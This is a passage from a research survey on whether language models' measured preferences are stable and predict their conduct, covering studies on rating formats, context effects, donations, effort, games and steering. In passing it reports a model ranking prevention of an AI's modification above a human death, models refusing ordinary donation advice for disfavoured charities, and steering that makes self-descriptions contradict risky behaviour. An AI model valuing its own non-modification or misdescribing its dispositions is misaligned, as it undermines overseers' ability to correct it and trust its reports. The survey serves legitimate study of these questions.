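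Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

logit P(A) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f,

where d_f is the number of levels by which option A is better on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.2 and efficacy 0.9, and the constant β₀ is zero. If drug A is two levels safer but two levels less effective, and the drugs are otherwise the same, the log-odds are 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. The model should then choose A about 65% of the time, and safety counts as the main reason because it contributes most to that choice.

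On 100 new problems in each of three subject areas, the formulas predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute that a model named matched the main reason in the formula only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches were near ties. In a related comparison, which used the option each model chose, the named attribute differed from the main reason in 42% of the closest cases but 11% of the clearest ones. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

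The formula could be wrong when it and the model identify different attributes as the reason for a choice, so Freedman and Toni tested 314 of these cases. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. The formula was therefore often a better guide to the model's behaviour than the model's own account.

These were artificial trade-offs between options of different quality, and the models were fairly small. Still, the results suggest that ratings such as those in the activities experiment are informative about a model's tendencies, as GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.82 also shows, but miss some of what drives its choices. A weak correlation could therefore come from inaccurate ratings or from a lack of preference.

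### What would settle the question

A better test would use pairs of activities for which the explanations predict different choices. Researchers could select pairs with equal welfare ratings and similar popularity but very different preference ratings, after rewording the rating questions to cover only the model's own taste. If preference has no effect, the model should pick the activity with the higher preference rating half the time. About 780 random picks, spread over many pairs, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%.

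Using invented activities would reduce the influence of familiar text. Researchers could describe a fictional festival and change one fact, such as whether the organisers release or kill the fish afterwards. The model would rate both versions in one set of conversations, and in another it would be asked to pick at random between one version and an unrelated activity. A value such as concern for animals should affect the ratings and the picks in the same direction, including when the festival involves birds or horses and the description uses different words.

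The clock experiment also needs a version in which the model states its rule before it sees the time and software applies the rule. If the correlation disappears, the model's preferences were influencing its choices through how it interpreted the number. A fixed rule and an unpredictable number should prevent the model from favouring the activities it likes, so if the correlation remains, the model may have found another way to favour them, or the test may be flawed.

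## Whether the preference survives a change of question

The activities experiment was convincing partly because Betley and colleagues asked about the same options in two ways, as ratings and as random picks, and the answers largely agreed. A value should produce similar answers across different wordings, list orders and answer formats. If a preference appears in only one kind of question, the question may have created it, as with some of the preferences that changed across Blumer and colleagues' 50 wordings.

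For underdetermined choices, the most important change to the question is replacing a list of options with an open request. Users usually let the model come up with the options, so they learn little from a preference that appears only in forced choices.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented the same 5,144 situations to open-weight models in three formats. The situations came from four existing collections and ranged from family disputes to dilemmas about deploying AI. In the first format, a model rated one possible response at a time on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the second, it chose between two responses, shown in both orders. In the third, it wrote a short answer without seeing any responses.

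The study covered 35 configurations (models with fixed settings), 15 of them base models. Eighteen of the 35, mostly base models, didn't give enough usable ratings and choices to compare. The other 17 chose the response they had rated higher more often than chance in all four collections. Ten configurations also met every requirement the researchers had set in advance. In these ten, the choice typically matched the higher rating 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half a match, and the highest rate was 86%.

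Free answers are harder to compare because they don't correspond to a listed response. Chetvergov and colleagues used software to label each text using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. They then ranked the values for each configuration in each format and measured how well the rankings agreed.

| Formats compared | Median correlation | Range across configurations |
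|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Rating and free answer | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choice and free answer | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |

Two unrelated rankings of ten values would have a correlation beyond ±0.65 about 5% of the time, so the typical correlation between choices and free answers doesn't establish a link in any single model. All 23 correlations were positive, which is unlikely to be chance. But the situations could explain this, since almost any sensible answer to a dangerous situation mentions safety. A better test would check whether a model's choices match its own free answers more closely than they match another model's.

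In one situation, GLM-4.7 Flash advised someone facing a divorce. When it rated possible responses, it gave its highest rating to focusing on personal growth and building a support network. When it chose between pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When it answered freely, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources. The rating and the free answer don't contradict each other, since someone could build a support network and also see a lawyer. But researchers who inferred the model's values from different formats would get different lists.

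The researchers also had each model choose between its own free answer and the ready-made responses. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the other response in both, and 0 if its choice depended on the order. All 17 configurations that met the requirements favoured their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. For example, a model would score 0.79 if it chose its own answer in 85% of comparisons and the other response in 6%, and its choice depended on the order in the remaining 9%.

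This is the strongest link between free answers and choices in the study, but it may not come from shared values. For the free answer, the models had to say what to do and why, while many of the ready-made responses only described an action. The models may have preferred an answer with reasons, a compromise that avoided the dilemma, or their own writing style. Offering each model another model's free answers would help separate these explanations.

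The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second. Ministral 8B chose the first option 66% of the time and Llama 3 8B 39%.

### How scoring can hide a stable preference

Chetvergov and colleagues would report a link between two formats' value profiles only if at least 80% of the situations in every collection had usable value labels. No configuration met this requirement, because their main scoring program detected no value in almost half of the free answers. They therefore treat the link to free answers as unmeasured rather than absent.

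Other programs found values in about 97% of the answers, but the values they identified often differed. One method ranked universalism, which includes concern for all people and for nature, first among the ten values, while the main program ranked it ninth. This was partly because one only detected whether a value was present, while the other also checked whether the text supported it.

An error in scoring one value can greatly weaken a correlation. If one value moves from first to ninth in one of two identical rankings of ten values, the correlation between them falls from 1 to 0.56. A program that consistently misjudged a single value could therefore produce a correlation close to 0.50 even if the model expressed the same values in every format. Thousands of answers would average out random mistakes, but not a consistent one. People also found the labelling difficult. Three annotators labelled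 200 of the answers, and their agreement on which values were present was only 0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, also found a weak link between short and long answers. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each action came with a list of values. In one, a woman must choose between disclosing her health status, which favours honesty and courage, and keeping it private, which favours privacy and independence. In the short format, the model chose an action, and the researchers estimated a score for each of 301 values with a method designed to rate individual players from the results of team games.

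In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more strongly preferred. In all five model families tested, the scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly, although instruction tuning strengthened the correlation slightly. Within the long format, rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either agreed with rankings from 5.

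The models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. An argument's position also may not reflect its importance, because a writer may open with the point that readers will find most familiar. Random variation further limits how high the correlation between formats can be. Suppose repeated long answers give rankings that correlate at 0.5 with each other, and repeated short answers give rankings that correlate at 0.9. Even if both formats reflect the same values, the expected correlation between them is only √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67. Nair and Wang sampled the long answers repeatedly, and OLMo-7B, one of the models with a weak correlation between formats, also gave inconsistent rankings across those samples.

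### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

*Mind the Gap* compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The stated rankings came from asking the models which of two values came first in general, and the revealed rankings came from their choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to choose one of the two options in both parts, how closely the two rankings matched varied widely from model to model.

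Stated preferences matched choices better when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 (405B), the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the stated ranking used only comparisons where the model volunteered a preference. This suggests that some stated preferences do predict choices, but that forced answers to the other questions had hidden the relationship.

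When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them. Some models were neutral so often that they made almost no choices from which to rank their values. A model that is neutral in 99% of 3,000 dilemmas makes only 30 decisions, which is very little information for ranking 16 values. Those 30 dilemmas may also be unusual. A correlation near zero in this case doesn't show that the model acted against its stated values.

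Discarding neutral answers also discards some evidence of consistency. If a model rates truthfulness and privacy as equally important, and then favours each in half of the dilemmas where they conflict, its choices match its answer, but this measure doesn't count the match. Treating "equal" as a tie would preserve that information. "Depends" is different, because the model may choose firmly once it is given the circumstances. "Depends" is a reasonable answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy in general, but less so to a dilemma that supplies the relevant details.

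*Mind the Gap* also tested whether showing a model its own stated ranking would make its choices match that ranking more closely. The effect was inconsistent, and for Claude models the match became worse. If the ranking accurately described how a model weighs values, a reminder should at least not worsen the match, although a list of 16 values may also distract from the details of a dilemma.

### Cycles when an option improves

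Ajayi and colleagues changed the options instead of the answer format. In the step-by-step test described earlier, the models' choices formed a cycle. They chose the improved version of an outcome over the original, but the improvement often didn't make them more likely to choose that outcome over something else.

For example, the researchers asked GLM-4.5 Hybrid, another Chinese model, to choose between saving an alligator from death and giving a person ten minutes of happiness. The happiness ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense the person had ever felt. The model became less likely to choose the person's happiness at two of the six increases in intensity, including the last.

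Sampling noise is probably not the main cause of these dips, because Ajayi and colleagues ran their trials at temperature zero and most choices were close to unanimous. Random variation can produce such dips when trials are independent. If two neighbouring versions had true win rates of 50% and 60%, 20 trials of each would put them in the wrong order about one time in five.

Wording is a more likely explanation. The fourth of the seven versions was the original outcome, here just that a human is happy for ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the much longer and more detailed versions on either side. One of the two dips came at the step from a detailed description of mild happiness to the short original. The model may therefore have responded to the amount of detail, as Llama seemed to do with the long description of the hotel club. Rewriting every version at the same length would test this.

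Even so, in about 95% of the series of versions, a version's quality helped predict choices the researchers had kept out of the fitting. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models have inherited regularities from their training data without valuing things coherently. They point out that models were less consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree, than about saving lives and species. But after quality checks, only one outcome about religion and three about personal freedom remained, so a few badly worded descriptions could explain the difference.

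The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, passing only 10% of the tests. The researchers' summary treats this as strong support for the idea that a base model contains many possible characters and that later training selects among them. But the score may be low partly because the researchers calculated it from the model's token probabilities, which almost never tie. Unlike a tuned model, the base model could therefore rarely pass by making the same choice at every step.

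### No value, or a value that depends on context

People's preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. In classic experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but often put a higher price on the second. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong post, reports that language models do something similar, though its author is unsure how to interpret the results. People don't usually conclude from such reversals that humans have no values.

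The same value can also lead to different choices. Someone who cares about kindness may be blunt with a colleague who wants honest criticism and gentle with a grieving friend. Similarly, there may be a good reason for a model's choices to change with the audience or purpose of its work, but not with the order of a list or a harmless paraphrase.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of countries and asked, for example, which had better "vibes" or was more democratic. The models answered either with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 (70B), changing the context significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%).

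Compared with each model's own average, all five models favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a video script, and countries of the Global North more when given no context. A standard test without context would therefore give a one-sided picture of how these models compare countries in actual use.

In a second experiment, the same models chose between 50 outcomes in five contexts. The outcomes included deaths averted, sums of money and more computing power for an AI. The broad order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The exchange rate between a typical pair of outcomes differed by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts, and by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme contexts.

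Changing the context altered some important comparisons. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a set of preferences, each tied to a context. They acknowledge that their experiment can't tell whether a context changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. For instance, a model asked for an essay may make the argument it expects a student to make.

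Comparisons between models can be more stable than the models' scores. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models choices between traditional and secular values, and between obedience and personal freedom. Changing the role or topic moved the models' scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that changing the language of 18 dilemmas shifted the choice rates of eight models by about 20 percentage points on average, while the relations between the models mostly stayed the same. A model could therefore be more secular than the others in every role even if its own score changes from role to role.

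Didenko and colleagues showed each item's options in the same order every time. The option that counted towards a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 items where a word check could identify it. A model that favoured second options could therefore rank high in every role and language. A small pilot found no substantial order effect, but they didn't record its size. They plan to repeat part of the test with both orders.

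Studies disagree about how much wording alone matters. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording moderately affected how models described their own values but barely affected their decisions in specific scenarios. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that edits to prompts and option formats greatly changed the measured values even when the meaning stayed the same, and that those values were only weakly linked to the actions models preferred. These changes are hard to explain as sensitivity to context, because the context stayed the same.

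### What would separate the explanations

An experiment that varies context and wording separately could distinguish a value that depends on context from an effect of how the question is asked. Suppose a model chooses between two recipes that are equally cheap, easy and popular, one vegetarian and one with meat. Researchers ask it to choose for a family blog and for a hunting magazine, wording each request in two ways and listing the recipes in both orders. The table shows how often it might choose the vegetarian recipe.

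| Explanation | Blog, wording 1 | Blog, wording 2 | Magazine, wording 1 | Magazine, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preference | 76% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Preference that depends on context | 79% | 77% | 34% | 36% |
| Artefact of the question | 80% | 41% | 44% | 78% |

In the second row, the choice changes with the readers but not with the wording, and in the third it changes with the wording for no good reason. Averaging each row would give 56.5% for the second and 60.75% for the third, and both models would seem to have a weak preference for vegetarian food.

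The second pattern could still come from the model's guess about what hunters like to eat. To test this, the researcher could tell the model that the magazine's readers enjoy both dishes equally. If the rate then rises to about 77%, the model probably prefers the vegetarian recipe in general and had set that preference aside for the magazine's readers. If the rate stays near 35%, the model may be imitating what hunting magazines usually print, or its own preference may differ in that setting.

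An explanation based on context has to predict new choices, or it could be used to explain away any inconsistency. If the model chooses meat for the magazine because of its readers, it should also tend to choose meat for a barbecue club's newsletter, and for dishes that weren't in the first experiment. The researcher should write down these predictions before collecting the answers. If the model's preferences change unpredictably with each new publication, it may have a separate habit for each kind of text, and calling those habits context-dependent values would add little.

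Using many wordings matters more in such a test than using many repetitions. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which raising the number of repetitions from 1 to 20 increased a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

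## Whether the preference predicts conduct in other tasks

A preference that holds across wordings and answer formats can still predict only how a model answers questions about preferences. Anyone who plans to use the model also needs to know whether the preference transfers, meaning that it predicts behaviour in other settings. A model that ranks one charity above another might recommend it more often, refuse fewer requests that involve it, or do better work when that charity receives the money. The evidence is strong for recommendations, fairly strong for refusals and weak for the quality of work.

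### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined all three kinds of conduct for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They tested five unnamed models from two companies, using 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of entities five times, and separately ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. The ranking from the paired comparisons correlated with the list ranking at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model.

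In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The researchers measured refusals by counting how often they had to repeat such a request before the model answered. They measured quality of work with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user explained that a right answer would win $1,000 for a named entity.

The table shows how closely each kind of conduct followed the model's preferences. A positive figure for refusals means the model refused less often when it preferred the entity.

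| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to advise | Reading accuracy | Refusals on reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The correlations for advice are so high partly because the advice question was almost the same as the question used to measure preferences. The researchers measured preferences by asking which entity had "the most positive impact on the world". People who donate usually want their money to do good, so a model can advise them by answering that question again. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, giving more to the more useful ones, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. A ranking by impact may also express a belief about the entities, which a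 model could hold without caring who gets the money.

Because models often refused to choose, Slama and colleagues also told them in the prompt about the $1,000 that the decision was subjective. They acknowledge that this wording may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. They also had the models begin their replies with a statement of compliance. Users who don't do this would get more refusals, but any advice they got would probably still follow the model's ranking.

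Refusals are better evidence of transfer because the models could show a preference without choosing either entity. They refused most often when they ranked both entities low. Three of the models also appealed to neutrality in 27–30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 1–2% for the most-preferred quarter. When refusing in the most-preferred quarter, they nearly always said that the gift was a personal decision.

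These correlations make individual refusals look more predictable than they are. Each entity's total came from 426 requests, which averages out most other influences. For single requests, the model's preferences for the two entities explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts. Controversy could also lead to both a low ranking and a refusal, without one causing the other. For example, a model trained to stay out of political disputes might rank a controversial organisation low and also avoid giving advice about it.

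On the reading questions, models B and C were more accurate when a preferred entity stood to gain, while model D was slightly less accurate. Model C's correlation was 0.64, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entity to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more right answers out of 9,427. Model C also refused more often when the money would go to an entity it ranked low, sometimes on the grounds that helping would be cheating, while model D refused more often for entities it preferred.

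Slama and colleagues then gave the models tools and harder tasks: 53 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 16 computer security puzzles from Cybench. They found no significant difference in performance between each model's five most and five least preferred entities, but they note that the tests could have missed small effects. If every run were independent and about 80% succeeded, the GAIA test would have had a good chance of detecting a gap of four percentage points or more, and the Cybench test a gap of eight or more. Both tests would have missed an effect as small as model C's on the reading questions.

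### When a preferred reward doesn't improve the work

Zhou and Ackerman tested effort more directly. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving people of a certain religion or country, saving animals and adopting political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison paired two texts the model wrote for the same task, one with a promised outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

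Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judges to test three other changes to the prompt. The last column shows how many of the 28 combinations of model and task had a clear improvement.

| Change to the prompt | How often its text won | 95% interval | Clear improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 |
| Direct appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 |
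| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | – |

The appeal for effort helps explain the first row, where a result near 50% could mean that the models were already writing as well as they could or that the judges couldn't recognise better writing. Either problem would also have kept the result for the appeal near 50%. But when the prompt urged the models to try harder, they wrote longer and more sophisticated texts, and the judges preferred them. The test could therefore detect a substantial improvement, but a preferred reward didn't produce one.

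A small improvement is still possible, since the 95% interval extends to 53.6%. These percentages exclude ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between rewards. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the result for preferred rewards to about 50.6%.

A model can follow an appeal for effort because it is an instruction. To respond to a reward, it must also go from wanting an outcome to writing a better essay to bring it about. The models may have ignored the sentence about the sponsor, but this is less likely given that they wrote worse texts when the same kind of sentence described a harmful outcome. However, safety training gives models a particular reason to withhold help from a harmful cause, so this result doesn't show that an attractive reward can motivate them.

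Most of the less preferred outcomes were still good, such as saving one person instead of a thousand, so a helpful model might try just as hard for either. Comparing rewards with no reward avoids this problem, but a higher utility still brought no reliable improvement, even when the reward was saving 1,000 lives. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either. In a separate coding test, they solved 57.7% of problems with a preferred reward, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with none.

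Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the overall quality of the work, as judged by a language model, at between 0.33 and 0.41. But the type of task explained 68% of the variation in the ratings. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive ones, such as counting from one to a billion, got low ratings. No model can finish counting to a billion, so its work on that task would score badly however motivated it was. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

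The ratings predicted choices more convincingly. In a separate conversation, Nahum and colleagues offered the models two tasks and had them carry one out. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher, and they were much more likely to choose a task if promised $1,000 for it. But rewards and encouragement didn't consistently improve the models' work, while telling a model that a task was pointless made its work worse.

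### Persistence with a failing payment

An exploratory experiment in the appendix of *Value Leakage* suggests that preferences can affect effort. Betley and colleagues told three models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient using a payment tool that always returned an error. They counted each model's attempts before it gave up, with 50 runs for each recipient. The models also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would like each recipient to get a $10 donation.

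All three models made more attempts on average for recipients they liked more, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients per model, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Claude's is above that threshold, GPT-5.5's is borderline and Gemini's is below it.

Claude and Gemini tried most often when they could choose the recipient themselves. Preference for particular recipients doesn't explain this, because the researchers also tested the models' favourite recipients directly, and the models tried less often. In 68% of its free-choice runs, Gemini was still trying when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns and about 149 attempts. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect, and free choice ranked ninth of 15 for persistence.

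Giving up early may also reflect caution. In one run, Claude tried three times to pay The Humane League, an animal charity, and then asked the user whether to continue. Asking is reasonable when a payment keeps failing, and a model might ask sooner when a recipient seems controversial. The researchers left outright refusals out of the analysis. GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Trump Campaign in 47 of 50 runs, so its average for that recipient came from three runs. Milder reluctance could still have reduced the number of attempts in the runs that were counted.

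This experiment also differs from the writing competition in that it measured how many times a model tried. Every attempt failed, so a model that tried 20 times did no better than one that tried three times. The user hadn't said how many times to try, and the models tried more often for some recipients than for others.

### From economic tests to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether preferences measured with standard economic questions predict how models play games in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three open models 15 choice tests, such as dividing money with another person or giving up money to protect the climate. The models also played three games against a scripted partner whose rules they knew. In each round, the models had ten tokens and, depending on the game, decided how many to contribute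 to a shared benefit, how many to contribute to avoid a shared loss, or how much to take from a limited resource.

From each setting, Abels and colleagues estimated how much a model cared about its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. Leaving out the last two, the value of an outcome is

(1 − a)X + aY,

where X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's and a is the model's altruism, from 0 to 1. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the model and gives the partner 0.8. Contributing then costs the model 0.4 tokens. A model that cares equally about both players (a = 0.5) should contribute, because 0.5 × 0.8 is more than 0.5 × 0.4. A model with a below one third should keep its tokens.

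All three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the choice tests, but almost no weight in any of the three games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games, though how much less varied with the game and the model. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the choice tests predicted.

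Estimates from one game were a better guide to the other games. Without any adjustment, they usually predicted choices at least as accurately as assuming that the models played perfectly according to their instructions. But the models in this comparison had detailed instructions about what to value, such as to care only about the environment. A model that follows the same instruction in two games will behave consistently in both, whatever it would prefer without the instruction. However, the near-zero altruism in all three games came from models without such instructions, so at least one tendency carried over without them.

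### Whether transfer depends on slack

A preference may carry over to a new task that also allows several acceptable choices, and fade when the task demands a correct or high-quality answer. This hypothesis would explain many of the results above. Training pushes models to do good work whoever benefits, but it does less to determine which of two acceptable options they choose.

A preference of constant strength could seem weaker when one answer is right. Suppose a preference adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer that benefits a certain charity. If two answers are equally good, the model chooses the one that benefits the charity 73% of the time instead of 50%. But if that answer is also the right one and already has log-odds of 4, the same preference raises its rate only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

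However, this can't explain why preferences mattered so little on the reading questions. An increase of 1 in log-odds would have raised model C's accuracy from 88.9% to 95.6%, but it rose only to 89.5%, an increase of 0.06 in log-odds. The effect may have been so small because a model that has misunderstood a passage can't correct its mistake just by preferring the charity that would benefit.

The hypothesis fits donation advice, choices between tasks and the picks in the activities experiment, where preferences predicted behaviour and the request allowed more than one answer. It also fits the failing payments. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that models steer conversations towards tasks they prefer or work less hard on the others. If the hypothesis is right, steering is a more likely problem than reduced effort.

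The game results don't fit the hypothesis, because the preferences from the choice tests didn't carry over consistently even though any number of tokens from 0 to 10 was a legal move. The hypothesis might still hold if the games' implied aim, to earn as many tokens as possible, leaves the model less freedom than the rules suggest, but that would need a separate test.

The writing competition fits only if slack is defined narrowly. An appeal for effort improved the models' texts, so they had room to write better or worse. Slack therefore has to mean freedom to choose among equally acceptable outputs, not freedom to do a worse job. But another difference between the tasks could also explain the result. In the donation question, the model chose between the entities directly, whereas in the competition the preferred outcome was only a possible consequence of good writing. Preferences may predict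 conduct only when the preferred thing is one of the options.

The Donation Bet is some evidence against this alternative, because the models shifted their estimates to benefit a good cause that wasn't among the possible answers. But an estimate in the bet determined where the money went, while a better essay only improved the chance of winning.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying slack and the role of the charities independently. Researchers would first measure which of two charities a model prefers, then make four kinds of request in new conversations. In two of these, the user would mention that each title's author will donate the fee to a different one of the charities.

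| Request | Charities are the options | Several answers are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these charities should I support? | Yes | Yes |
| Which charity spent less on administration, according to these accounts? | Yes | No |
| Which of these two equally good titles should I use for my report? | No | Yes |
| Which of these two titles follows the style guide? | No | No |

The second and third requests would show whether the preference's influence depends on slack or on having the charities among the options. If it depends on slack, the preference should influence the model's choice between the equally good titles but barely affect how it reads the accounts. If it depends on the charities being among the options, the preference should affect how the model reads the accounts but barely influence its choice of title. In the second and fourth requests, the right answer should favour each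 charity equally often. A preference would then show up as more mistakes when the right answer favours the other charity than when it favours the preferred one. With accuracy around 90%, the researchers would need about 1,600 answers in each case to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three percentage points.

In a slightly modified payment experiment, the user could tell the model to try exactly ten times. If slack explains the earlier differences, they should disappear, because the model no longer decides how long to continue. If it still gives up sooner on recipients it dislikes, its preferences can affect its work even when the instructions leave no choice. For the games, the researchers could tell some models to earn as much as possible and others that they may pursue any aim they like. If an implied aim held the models' preferences back before, the second group should play much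 more as the choice tests predict.

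## What trained-in dispositions and internal interventions show about causes

A measured preference can predict a model's behavior elsewhere without causing it, because the same training may have produced both. Researchers can test causes more directly by training a known disposition into a model and checking whether it shows in the model's free choices, or by changing something inside the model and checking whether its choices change.

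### Training in a known character

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small open models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful advice. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions in character, and training pushed the small models towards those answers and away from their own. Further training used reflections the small models wrote on their new character and conversations they held with themselves.

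The researchers measured the result by giving the model a choice that the prompt left open. Each prompt named two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers turned 25,000 of these judgments into Elo scores and repeated the test with three wordings, one of which told the model to choose at random.

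The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models also came to avoid opposing traits, although the statements described only the desired behaviour.

Free choices can therefore reveal a disposition when the observer already knows what to look for. Finding an unknown disposition is harder. This test was also easy in one respect, because the training was about character and the options were character traits. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher model for the personas and the judge of the answers, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of judging can be circular.

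### Risky choices and self-description

*Tell Me About Yourself*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, used narrower training. The researchers trained a model on examples of choosing gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, but didn't train it to describe this behaviour. They then asked the model about itself.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 (9B). They asked the model, among other things, whether it preferred risk or safety and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. All of its answers to the test questions matched the trained behaviour.

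They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where W₀ is an original weight matrix, B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, called the rank, and α sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, an adapter of rank 1 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. One such adapter in a single layer was enough to produce the self-descriptions.

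An even simpler change, adding a single steering vector, reproduced the self-descriptions just as reliably as the adapter. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA training often amounts to adding a constant vector that pushes the model towards a general concept. A push towards "risk" would make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked about itself, without observing its own choices. Such a push is more general than a habit of choosing the larger prize, but it doesn't show that the model has insight into its values.

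A model's ordinary risky choices may not come from such a general push. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models in two games. Turning over more cards in one game, or pumping a balloon further in the other, could bring a larger reward or a loss. The models also answered two questionnaires. The table shows in how many combinations of method, model and test the steering had a clearly larger effect than random vectors did.

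| Source of the steering vector | Changed behaviour in the games | Changed answers to the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a personality or a risk-taker | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | weak and inconsistent |

The vectors from a model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. A general preference for risk should carry over from the card game to the balloon game, so these vectors seem to capture something specific to each game. The instruction vectors also look less general than they first appeared, since they lost about two thirds of their effect on behaviour when Kocielnik and colleagues removed cues such as choosing a larger quantity. The researchers could usually make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by combining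 a vector that changed behaviour with an opposite one that changed self-description.

Training can create a disposition that links a model's choices to its self-description, but we can't assume that a model without that training has the same link.

### Harmful answers after narrow training

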